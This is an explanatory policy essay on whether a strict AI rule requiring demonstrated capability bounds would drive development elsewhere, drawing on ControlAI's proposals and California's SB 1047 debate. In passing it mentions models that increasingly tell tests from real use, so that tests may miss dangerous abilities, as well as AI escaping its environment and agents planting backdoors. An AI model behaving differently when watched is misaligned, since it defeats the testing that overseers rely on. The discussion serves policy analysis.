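# Would a bounded-operation rule in one jurisdiction push general-purpose AI development elsewhere?

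## What a bounded-operation rule asks for and why it might move development

A bounded-operation rule legally requires developers to specify and demonstrate limits on what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can or will do before they build or deploy it. Engineers calculate how much load a bridge will carry before it is built, and supporters of the rule want something similar for AI. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on extinction risk from advanced AI, has drafted versions for Britain and the United States.

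The standard objection to a bounded-operation rule is that if one state or country adopted it alone, companies would build the same systems elsewhere, or somebody would release them as files for anyone to download. On this view, the jurisdiction would give up an industry and gain little or no safety. How strong this argument is depends a good deal on the rule in question.

### Models, weights and compute

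A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that an optimisation procedure adjusts using enormous amounts of data. Some models do one job, but others, such as those behind ChatGPT, are general-purpose, which the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as able to perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. A general-purpose model can also do things its developer never planned for, which causes most of the difficulty in setting limits on it.

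A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access, which lets it monitor use, refuse requests and withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights instead, anyone can download this open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it, and the developer cannot take the copies back.

Regulators who want to single out the most powerful models usually use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can estimate it in advance, and more compute has generally meant more capability. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti, ControlAI's founder, called compute a very good proxy, but still a proxy. Better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations, and a model that spends longer computing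 each answer can do better than its training compute would suggest.

### ControlAI's licences and prohibitions

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning several governments' AI safety institutes into independent regulators with licensing powers. Developers would need a licence before training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, and would have to submit detailed plans for reducing risk, including a procedure for shutting the system down.

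Cloud providers and data centres that operate above 10^17 FLOP per second would need a compute licence. This threshold measures speed, whereas the training threshold of 10^25 FLOP measures total computation. A site running at exactly 10^17 FLOP per second would take 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to reach the training threshold. The compute licence therefore covers sites much too small to train a leading model alone in any practical time. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, at their rated speed, would be enough to need a licence. Licence holders would track their hardware and check who their customers are.

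The application licence is for developers who build products on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic where the product adds no significant capability. The American version, ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), would also require applicants to declare the purpose and sector. A footnote explains that a company might otherwise build a dangerous general-purpose model and seek approval for only one narrow use of it.

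The brief pairs its licences with four prohibitions that apply to all models, including those below the compute thresholds. Three bar AI systems from surpassing human intelligence in general tasks, escaping their designated environments, or improving other AI systems. The fourth, headed "No Unbounded AIs", is that nobody should develop or deploy a system without a safety case, which the brief describes as a robust argument for why the AI won't use "the capabilities of concern". The regulator could respond to a breach by revoking licences, deleting the system and pursuing the developer criminally.

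Small differences in wording change what the rule forbids. The British edition of ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* forbids systems for which a robust safety case "cannot be made". Read literally, that is looser than requiring a completed safety case, since a developer without one could reply that somebody could write it. The sources also differ on when the rule applies. The briefs cover development as well as deployment, while *Local detours on a narrow path*, a critique of ControlAI's wider plan, describes the safety case as a condition of deployment. A company that faces only a deployment ban can train at home and sell abroad, but if the ban also covers development, it has to move the training run abroad too.

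The wider plan is *A Narrow Path*, which ControlAI's team published in 2024. Its first phase consists of national measures meant to prevent superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) for 20 years, and international institutions follow. The plan calls for a response that is "coordinated rather than unilaterally imposed", so a ban in one country was not meant to be the end state. But it also calls for countries to adopt the national measures immediately, and one country has to act before the others.

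The current candidate for such a rule is Britain, where ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* would prohibit the development of superintelligence and restrict its precursors, "as a first step toward an international agreement". MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) dates the bill's arrival in Parliament to September 2026. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills introduced by individual members without government backing very rarely become law. If such a bill did pass, the relocation argument would be strongest in the years between the national ban and any international agreement.

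### Why a chess program is easier to bound than a chatbot

The ban depends entirely on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The idea came to AI policy from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketches one for an imaginary model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument, known as an inability argument, is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it stays below a set of capability red lines. The evidence consists of test results and reports from outside attackers. The scope allows for about a year of improvement from better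 prompting and surrounding software, plus some further training, after which the developer must write a new case.

The rule is strict because it treats a system as unsafe until the argument for its safety is convincing. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their sketch would be good enough even for near-term systems, and they say that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of more dangerous future ones. They also report a long-standing complaint from other industries that safety cases can give false assurance because an adequate one is hard to write or review. Leading AI developers have since added safety cases to their safety policies, though *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) still calls the debate about them "nascent".

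The fullest definition of "bounded" is in a forum post, Mateusz's *Bounded AI might be viable*. The post describes a Bounded AI as a system that can have large effects, but only inside a chosen domain, and whose effects there obey certain constraints. An Unbounded AI is one on whose capabilities "we can't put justified upper bounds" that would exclude catastrophe. Because the definition depends on what people can justify, a harmless model counts as unbounded if nobody can show that it is harmless.

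Mateusz classifies a system by asking how far its effects could go and how easily operators could interrupt them, both inside and outside the domain. The system is bounded if these four answers are enough to infer that deploying it will not cause unacceptable damage. The answers must cover the whole assembly of model, tools, filters and human checks, because a model can gain abilities when a developer connects it to tools and lose them when someone monitors it.

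A chess program receives a position and returns a legal move. However strong it becomes, an inspector can see from its interface that it outputs only chess moves, without knowing how it picks them. Miotti gave the Future of Life Institute two examples with more practical value: a network that scans medical images for cancer, and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. A developer can say with some confidence that neither will hack a computer, as long as nobody connects it to tools that could.

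A general model produces text, which can be a poem, a working computer program or instructions for growing a pathogen, so the interface rules out almost nothing. Any limit has to come from facts about the model's abilities, which developers learn mostly by testing. Completing a task shows that a model has the ability, but failing doesn't show that it lacks it, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt, better tools or more computing time. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that AI agents often fail for incidental reasons, such as a CAPTCHA or an infrastructure fault, so finding the upper limit requires expensive best-case attempts, sometimes with human help. Benchmarks can also overstate a model's abilities, but underestimates are the bigger problem for a rule about maximum capability.

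This has already happened with help in developing biological weapons, a capability that every regulator would list. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. They add that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so tests could miss dangerous abilities.

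Miotti thinks bounding a general model is possible but "just hasn't been done". A developer might show, for instance, that a model's training data contained no chemistry and that the model had not picked any up indirectly. That seems fair for chemistry, but it is harder to see how it would work for software. One of Mateusz's examples of Bounded AI is a programming agent that must be capable of software engineering but unable to plant backdoors. Anyone good enough to keep backdoors out of a program knows roughly how to put one in. Mateusz calls domains "high-risk" when the useful abilities are hard to separate from the damaging ones, and concedes that such domains are common. He is optimistic partly because the models of early 2025 had odd gaps, such as one that could answer PhD-level questions but not play tic-tac-toe well, but he admits that such gaps may not last.

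### Four rules, from lenient to strict

People who argue about whether AI regulation drives companies away often have quite different laws in mind. One useful way to rank these laws is by what happens under each when nobody knows a model's limits.

| Rule | What the developer must produce | If nobody knows the model's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | A public account of how it tests for risks and handles them | It may go ahead |
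| Take reasonable care | Precautions that a court would accept as careful | It may go ahead if the precautions were reasonable |
| Exclude hazardous capabilities | Evidence that the model lacks certain listed abilities | It must wait until the evidence settles those abilities |
| Demonstrate bounds | A safety case, without which the system is unlawful | It may not build or deploy the model |

California's SB 53 (2025) requires the largest developers to publish a plan. Early versions of its failed predecessor, SB 1047, had language about excluding hazardous capabilities, but the final version instead required reasonable care.

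On the stricter rules, *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) argues that licensing and prohibition are "two sides of the same coin", because an activity is unlawful until the applicant proves otherwise. That is right about the legal default, but it doesn't address how many applicants can prove it. Coverage matters too. *Taking control* (2023), an earlier proposal, forbids training above one compute threshold, requires affirmative evidence of safety above a lower one, and leaves everything else alone. ControlAI's ban on unbounded systems has no compute threshold below which systems are exempt. Outright bans are harsher still. The Office of Senator Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* describes an American bill that would imprison people who try to get around the ban for up to 20 years. The bill also includes export controls and a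 search for international agreements.

The boundary between excluding capabilities and demonstrating bounds is less clear than the table suggests. Miotti described the capabilities of concern as whatever a jurisdiction considers dangerous or illegal, which is a list. ControlAI's brief allows an argument that the AI *won't use* a capability, whereas an exclusion rule requires the capability to be absent. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates these two kinds of argument. An intrinsic argument can be that the system is incapable of serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it. A control argument is that the system is capable of harm but restrictions prevent it, and that nobody will steal the weights or modify the system to remove the restrictions.

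Large companies might be able to meet the rule for models on their own servers if the regulator accepted control arguments. If the regulator instead insisted on justified upper bounds on capability, there might be no developer of a leading general-purpose model that could comply. Under either reading, developers of open-weight models would struggle to comply once their models became capable of serious harm, because they cannot guarantee that nobody will modify the released weights.

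### The relocation argument in four premises

Spelled out, the argument needs all of the following:

1. The rule costs developers of general-purpose models a great deal, or they cannot meet it at all.
2. Those developers, or others, can continue outside its reach.
3. What they build there is about as capable as what the rule stopped.
4. The risks of those systems come back across the border.

If the rule imposes a heavy cost and developers can avoid it by going elsewhere, development would move. The rule would still make the jurisdiction safer if models built abroad were weaker or their risks stayed abroad, so the argument that it would be pointless must also assume that neither is true. Someone who gives each of these four premises an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give about a 41% chance that all four hold. The premises are probably not independent, and each comes in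 degrees, but the calculation is a reason not to accept the conclusion just because every step sounds plausible.

Whether the burden is prohibitive depends first on what regulators accept. It would be prohibitive if no reviewer would pass a safety case for a leading general model, or if passing meant removing the abilities that customers pay for. It would not be if control arguments were enough, or if developers learned to build general models that demonstrably lack certain abilities. ControlAI told the US government that narrow AI would remain available for uses from cancer research to national security, so the burden would fall mainly on general-purpose work. That burden could be heavy because the same package also bans AIs from improving AIs. Miotti described GPT-4 considerably helping to develop GPT-5 as a clear violation, and acknowledged that OpenAI and Anthropic were already using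 their models to speed up their engineers. One commenter on *A Narrow Path* observed that the definition behind the ban seems to cover nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT.

Development can continue outside the rule's reach in two ways. In relocation, a regulated company moves its incorporation, staff, training runs or product releases. In substitution, nobody moves, but developers who were already abroad do more because the regulated ones do less. Development is more likely to continue out of reach if moving costs less than complying, or if foreign rivals have the chips, money and people to expand. It is less likely to do so if the law applies to anyone who sells into the home market, wherever they train, or if suppliers of chips and cloud computing will not serve those who leave. The size of the effect can be measured by the leakage rate, which is the extra activity elsewhere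 divided by the activity stopped at home.

The effect on capability depends on how far foreign and open-weight models trail the leaders, and what would happen to that gap if the leaders stopped. Followers learn from the leaders' published work and can train their own models on the outputs of stronger ones, a technique called distillation. If they depend on this, halting the leaders slows everyone, but if they make their own advances, the gap only delays when they catch up. Another commenter on *A Narrow Path* thought its main weakness was that regulating large data centres does not easily block improvements in algorithms, which let a developer reach the same capability with less compute.

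Whether the risks come back depends on the harm. A flawed medical chatbot sold only abroad hurts patients abroad, but a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen can start anywhere. The risks are more likely to come back if people can download the foreign model or use it remotely, and less likely if the harm requires a local seller or defenders at home can cope. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that once catastrophically dangerous models exist, containing them would mean monitoring even small clusters of AI chips, and that never training them would cost far less.

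ControlAI accepts this last premise in its most extreme form, having told the government that superintelligence threatens the United States "no matter who creates it". It therefore cannot dismiss the relocation argument by saying that other countries' AI is their own problem. It has to show that a rule in one country would slow the others down, or bring them to an agreement before they build superintelligence.

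## The relocation argument in California's 2024 frontier-model bill

In February 2024, California Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, which opponents said would drive AI companies out of the state. It covered "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training compute. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, so no developer had to choose between complying and leaving. The debate still produced an unusually full record of the relocation argument, because politicians, companies and consultants had to put in writing who they thought would leave. The bill's central duty also changed several times, which makes it possible to check whether the warnings changed with it.

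### From excluding capabilities to taking reasonable care

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyses the March draft, an early version with the bill's strictest wording. Before training a covered model, a developer had to work out whether it could make a "positive safety determination". It could do so only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, while leaving a margin for safety and allowing for whatever outside experts might add by training the model further.

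The bill defined a hazardous capability as one that made certain disasters significantly easier to cause. These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and the same amount of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person. The developer had to certify its determination under penalty of perjury.

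This standard of proof is close to a demonstrated bound. It is roughly the inability argument from a safety case, applied to a list of capabilities. But the March draft did not require developers to meet it before building a model. A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model if it secured the weights, built in a way to shut the model down and followed a written safety protocol, unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. After training, it had to test the model. If it still could not exclude the capabilities, it could release the model with reasonable safeguards, subject to the same limit on risk. A bounded-operation rule would make a model with unknown limits unlawful, whereas the March draft only attached more duties to it.

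An April amendment made this clearer. In that version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the positive safety determination became a "limited duty exemption", and the bill authorised developers to decide whether they qualified, which it had previously required. The standard stayed the same. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the bill still contained the "reasonably exclude" wording when the Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May.

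The forum post *Thoughts on SB 1047* explains how a developer could rule out hazardous capabilities in a model that did not exist yet. The developer could argue that its planned model would be weaker than one that already had an exemption, or weaker than a model outside the bill's scope that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities". This helps companies that are following others, but not whoever is training the most capable model so far, since there is no stronger model to compare it with. The leading developers, whose departure people were worried about, would therefore have started their biggest training runs under the full set of duties.

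The California Legislature's 5 June text of the bill lowered the standard of proof by replacing "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance", and added that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes the changes as a response to industry groups. The same amendment limited the bill to models whose training compute cost more than $100 million and removed a clause that had covered cheaper models with similar performance.

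Two weeks later the exemption disappeared. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) instead proposed that the developer's safety protocol give reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing "an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm". This probably mattered more than the change from excluding to assuring. The earlier drafts rewarded a developer for showing what its model could not do, whereas a developer could now concede that its model was able to help with a weapon and argue that its safeguards kept the risk low, which is a control argument. The committee stressed that the bill did not create a licensing regime or ban AI above some amount of compute.

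Further amendments in August also removed the assurance. The final text, archived as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. In judging that care, a court would consider, among other things, how the developer's protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. If nobody in the industry knew how to establish a model's limits, a developer that had not done so would have had a decent defence.

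The final bill still prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and some people expected this prohibition to matter in practice. In a comment published with *Guide to SB 1047*, one person pointed out that so much software is insecure that a competent coding model could do more than $500 million of damage once users bypassed its restrictions. The commenter feared that such models would become "essentially illegal". Whether they would have been illegal depended on whether a court would find the risk unreasonable, which no court ever had to decide.

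### Who would leave, according to the opponents

The bill split people who usually agree. Fortune (2024) reported that Nancy Pelosi had joined other Californian Democrats in Congress in opposing it, while the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported it. Several opponents predicted departures from California, but they differed on who or what would leave.

A coalition of policy groups, many of them free-market, wrote to the legislature in June, while the limited duty exemption was still in the bill. They started from the first premise of the relocation argument, that developers cannot meet the rule. They read the exemption as requiring developers to guarantee, before training, that nobody could misuse their models, and argued that this was impractical for general-purpose technology. They warned that the cost of compliance could push businesses out of California and discourage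 new ones from forming. They added that the state budget relied so heavily on capital gains tax that even a marginal shift of start-ups to other states would hurt it.

Opponents had a point about general-purpose models, since few at the frontier could have qualified for the exemption. But a developer without the exemption could still go ahead under the safeguards, and the June text expressly ruled out certainty as the standard. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) lists the confidence threshold for safety among the provisions that opponents misstated.

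The coalition's sharper argument was that, because compute gets cheaper, the compute threshold would cover a company that trained a model for just over $100 million but might exempt a competitor that trained a similar one for less six months later. This argument is about substitution, and it would apply even if no regulated company relocated.

Representative Zoe Lofgren, a San Jose Democrat, wrote to Wiener on 7 August as the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee (2024). She saw "a real risk" that companies would "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California". She called this "not entirely speculative" and gave one example, Meta's decision to keep its advanced multimodal models out of Europe. Incorporating elsewhere may not involve moving any engineers, and many Californian companies are already incorporated in Delaware. Withholding a model from Californians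 is a very different step, because the company gives up customers in a very large market.

The letter from OpenAI (2024), signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, followed on 21 August. Kwon quoted Lofgren's sentence with approval, so the two letters should not count as independent evidence. He himself predicted that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to "leave the state in search of greater opportunity elsewhere". He did not write that OpenAI would move or give an example of anyone who planned to. He spent most of the letter arguing that regulating frontier models was a job for the federal government. That is an objection to a state acting alone, and it is compatible with quite strict rules.

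On 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups asked Newsom to veto the bill. CalChamber (2024) predicted that the bill would send investment to technology hubs inside and outside the United States and allow other countries to dominate AI. It also warned that the bill would stop Californian businesses from developing technology that could protect people against dangerous models built elsewhere. Together, these claims cover most of the relocation argument. By then the bill required reasonable care, but CalChamber still objected to "unrealistic guarantees". It asked whether a developer could ever reasonably proceed without totally eliminating the possibility of harm by a third party. Under the final text a developer surely could, because the bill prohibited unreasonable risks and instructed courts to compare a developer's precautions with those of its peers.

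The central duty weakened considerably between March and September, but the warnings hardly did. Perhaps opponents thought the remaining burden was still heavy enough to drive companies away, or perhaps they would have predicted an exodus under almost any version. Either way, the warnings are little help in judging how strict a law has to be before developers leave.

### The Encina study

Only one of these predictions came with a study. Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (12 August 2024) concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries would shut down or leave the state if the bill passed. The study lists no funder. It is hosted on a CalChamber website, and CalChamber led the business coalition against the bill and promoted the findings in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*.

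Encina collected published statistics about the industry. It did not survey companies, model their decisions or estimate how many would leave. It reported that California had 32 of the 50 companies on a Forbes list of the most promising privately held AI companies, and that Bay Area start-ups received $27.4 billion in 2023, or 52.6% of the world's funding for AI start-ups. These figures measure how much California could lose but not how likely it is to lose any of it.

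The argument that companies would leave rests on legal uncertainty, and Encina took much of it from a question-and-answer page by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It was unclear, for instance, whether researchers' salaries or earlier training runs counted towards the $100 million. For large companies, Encina cited research showing that attackers could get round the safety restrictions of several leading models, and inferred that developers might be unable to affirm that no unreasonable risk existed. This is a reasonable concern about the bill, but it does little to show that companies would leave.

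The job figures are also much too broad. Encina counted 111,259 employees, $24.0 billion in wages and about $1.86 billion in state income tax, assuming for the tax figure that all the workers file as single people. These totals are for an entire industry code, which covers research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences except nanotechnology and biotechnology. According to Encina, the code includes OpenAI and Anthropic, but it also includes thousands of establishments that would never spend $100 million training a model. Encina also miscalculated the growth in capital gains tax from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as 32%, when it is about 132%, and CalChamber repeated the mistake.

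If a tenth of that income tax left the state, California would lose about $186 million a year. The study gives no reason for choosing a tenth over a hundredth or a half. In its own letter to Newsom, CalChamber put the loss in future tax revenue at tens of millions of dollars. Fifty million would be under 3% of Encina's income-tax total, which is hard to reconcile with substantial portions of the industry disappearing.

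Encina said companies would mostly move to other American states, which already have clusters of AI companies and are cheaper to move to than foreign countries. Such moves would matter a lot to California's treasury, but they would not necessarily free the companies from the bill.

### Whether moving would have helped

Wiener thought the bill would not push AI development out of California. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), sent to Lofgren on 11 August, he wrote that the duties were triggered by "doing business in California" and not by a developer's location. A company that trained its model elsewhere would escape them only if it did no business in what he called the world's fifth largest economy. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, made the same case to the House Democrats in *Setting the Record Straight*. Gandhi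 wrote that leaving the California market was "not a sensible business calculation", given how little compliance would cost.

The bill's text supports Wiener on location. The final version in AGORA defines a developer as "a person that performs the initial training of a covered model", and a person as any individual, company or other non-governmental body. Neither definition mentions a place, and the first duties begin before training, so on the face of it they would apply to training done in Texas or Toronto.

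But the bill does not contain the words "doing business in California" either, and it has no clause on territorial reach. Its definitions mention the state's territory only in connection with critical infrastructure. Read literally, the bill covered a foreign developer with no Californian customers. In practice, a Californian court could hear a case only if the company had some connection to the state, and the US Constitution limits how far a state can regulate conduct elsewhere. Wiener's phrase is best understood as a prediction about whom the state could ultimately reach. That prediction may well have been a good one, but he was wrong to present the phrase as the trigger in the bill.

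Lofgren's option of incorporating elsewhere would therefore have achieved little, particularly since the bill required courts to disregard corporate formalities where related companies had structured themselves to avoid liability and the structure would frustrate enforcement. The other option, withholding a model from Californians, would not have been enough for a company that stayed in San Francisco, because its duties before training did not depend on where it later sold the model. To escape the law, a developer would probably have had to both leave the state and give up the California market.

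Few companies would do that to avoid the bill's penalties. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could bring a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the compute used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model at the bill's $100 million threshold, the maximum would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. However, courts could also award damages and order a developer to stop.

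Wiener's reply is weaker against the other predictions. An engineer who moves to Austin because California feels hostile isn't trying to escape a legal duty, so it doesn't matter to the engineer that the duty applies to the employer wherever it moves. An investor can fund a company with no connection to California. Californians can also download a model's weights even if they were published in another state.

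Wiener also wrote that opponents had made similar claims whenever California regulated to protect the public, including when it passed its data privacy law, and that the predictions "have consistently proven false". He gave no figures. His evidence was that California remained the centre of the technology industry, but it could have done so while losing a fair number of companies. Still, the privacy law does count against the more dramatic forecasts, because the exodus predicted then didn't happen.

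### The reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024) never wrote in his veto message that companies would leave California. He opened the message by noting that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against curtailing innovation, so the veto is easy to misread as a win for the relocation argument.

His main objection was that the bill selected models by their cost and the computation used to train them. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, and that it applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large system performed them. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

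Newsom came close to rejecting the opponents' view on California acting alone. "A California-only approach may well be warranted", he wrote, especially if Congress did nothing. Lofgren didn't mention relocation either when she welcomed the veto. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she asked for a framework based on empirical data and repeated that AI was a federal matter.

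A veto message is a public justification, so fear of losing companies may have weighed on Newsom more than he said. But anyone who cites the veto as official agreement that the bill would have driven developers away needs another source for that claim.

### Three disclosure laws

LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that SB 53, also by Wiener, became law in California on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the framework covers, among other things, how the developer secures unreleased weights, responds to safety incidents and manages risks from using its own models internally. A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it makes a new frontier model available to anyone outside the company. None of these requirements obliges a developer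 to show that a model lacks a particular ability.

New York and Illinois followed California with their own laws. The Governor of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers would amend it. The amended version of March 2026 closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It also leaves out distilled models, which the original covered, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in 2026. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) described the act as building on the other two to create a national standard led by the states.

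DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) compares the three:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Reach | No minimum activity in the state | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | No minimum activity, but developers must file a statement and pay a fee to operate there |
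| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly, for large developers |
| Highest penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The California, New York and Illinois laws apply regardless of where a company has its headquarters. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that they cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world. Moving from San Francisco to New York or Chicago would not exempt a company, and moving to Texas would do so only if the company also cut off users in all three states.

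It is not established whether any frontier developer has moved, or withheld a model, because of these laws. DLA Piper's comparison mentions no such case, but one wouldn't expect a compliance guide to. Only California's law is in force, and it took effect less than a year ago. Answering the question would require records of which models each company released in which states, and of where it hired staff and trained its models before and after the law. Even then, the law's effect would be hard to isolate, because companies also move for cheaper rent and lower taxes, and a chief executive who dislikes regulation may blame it for a move the company would have made anyway.

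There is better evidence that at least one developer found the burden tolerable. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53 lists San Francisco-based Anthropic among the bill's supporters. Some trade groups, including the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill after amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

### Why the weaker laws prove little about a strict one

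If it turns out that no developers left, that would undercut the claim that any state law on frontier AI would drive them out of California. But we would learn very little about a bounded-operation rule, because we would expect developers to stay under a disclosure law whether or not they would leave under a strict one. Publishing a safety framework takes some staff time and might prompt awkward questions, whereas a ban on models whose limits nobody can demonstrate could force a company to withdraw its main product.

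Seeing no developer leave over a disclosure law is only weak evidence that a bounded-operation rule wouldn't drive developers out, as an example with invented numbers shows. Someone might start out 50% confident that the rule would drive developers out, and put the chance that nobody leaves over a disclosure law at 95% if that is true and 99% if it is false. Seeing nobody leave should then lower that person's confidence to about 49%. A departure over a disclosure law would be far more informative, since a company that left over disclosure requirements would presumably also leave over a ban.

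Even SB 1047 would have been an imperfect test had Newsom signed it, since its final version asked only for reasonable care.

The bill's defenders argued that nobody would leave because its requirements were light. Gandhi quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley scholar of regional economies, as saying that Silicon Valley would not disappear because of "reasonable regulation that carries a small burden of compliance". Wiener assured Lofgren that the requirements were modest, and contrasted them with making developers get a licence before they build or deploy an advanced model. He pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended licensing to the US Senate in 2023. Supporters of ControlAI's licences and prohibitions can use Wiener's point that a law can still apply to a company after it moves to another jurisdiction, but not his assurance that the company would have little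 reason to move.

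## What it takes to move a developer, and how to count what moves

To avoid a bounded-operation rule, a company has to move whatever the rule applies to, which could be its incorporation, product releases, staff or training runs. Some of these are much easier to move than others. Opponents of SB 1047 predicted several kinds of departure but rarely explained which would be enough to escape the bill.

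### Four things that can move

A company can easily move its incorporation to another state or country, usually within weeks. Tax bills, shareholder votes and existing contracts can slow this down, but the company doesn't have to move anything physical. It escapes only the rules that apply to companies registered in the jurisdiction it leaves. A bounded-operation rule limited to those companies would be badly drafted, since where a company is registered doesn't affect how dangerous its model is.

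Product releases can move even faster, because a developer can leave a country out of a launch or block its users within days. Developers keep a product in a country mainly for the revenue, including future revenue from customers who would otherwise sign up with a competitor. Withholding a product lets a developer avoid a rule about what it sells or deploys in the jurisdiction, but not a rule about what it builds there. Developers sometimes withhold products, as Meta did in Europe. But the UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an impact assessment, notes that leading developers have not pulled their models out of the EU over its transparency requirements.

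Staff take longer to move because researchers have families, and many have visas that tie them to a country or an employer. A leading developer also depends on people who are hard to replace, some of whom would rather join a nearby competitor than emigrate. A company can open a foreign office in months, but moving most of a research organisation would probably take years. Moving its staff lets the company escape rules about what people do inside the jurisdiction, such as a development ban that covers engineers who direct a training run in another country. It also makes the company's executives harder to prosecute.

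The engineers and chips for a training run do not have to be in the same place, so someone in London can start a run in Texas. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, point out that developers often rent large-scale compute because data centres cost so much to build, although some leading developers run their own or have exclusive partnerships with cloud companies. A developer that can rent enough chips abroad could move its next run in weeks. Heim and colleagues warn that AI work will migrate to laxer countries unless many countries take part in overseeing cloud companies.

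A developer can move a training run quickly only to a few places. Advanced models need data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, and a cloud company may not have that many free. Building a new site takes years if it has to wait for power and a grid connection. Export rules limit where the best chips can go, and a developer that worries about theft will not want to keep unreleased weights in a country it doesn't trust. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that only a few countries have the compute, energy and technical talent to develop frontier systems, and that most others lack even the chips to train large models. A developer that does move a training run escapes rules about what happens in local data centres, such as the compute licences that ControlAI proposes.

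To escape a rule as broad as ControlAI's, a company would have to train its models abroad, employ its researchers abroad and give up its customers at home, which would be slow and very expensive. A company can escape a rule that covers only one activity by moving just that activity.

### British copyright law and where companies train

Britain's copyright law is an example of a rule that applies to only one activity. A developer that trains a commercial model in Britain generally needs permission to copy protected works, but British law does not clearly cover training done elsewhere. In the United States, developers argue that fair use lets them train on such works without a licence. From December 2024 to February 2025, the British government consulted on whether to change its law.

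In its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), OpenAI wrote that companies choose where to train models according to "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance". It added that complex and expensive compliance requirements would give developers incentives to train elsewhere, and that Britain's energy costs and planning system also had to be competitive.

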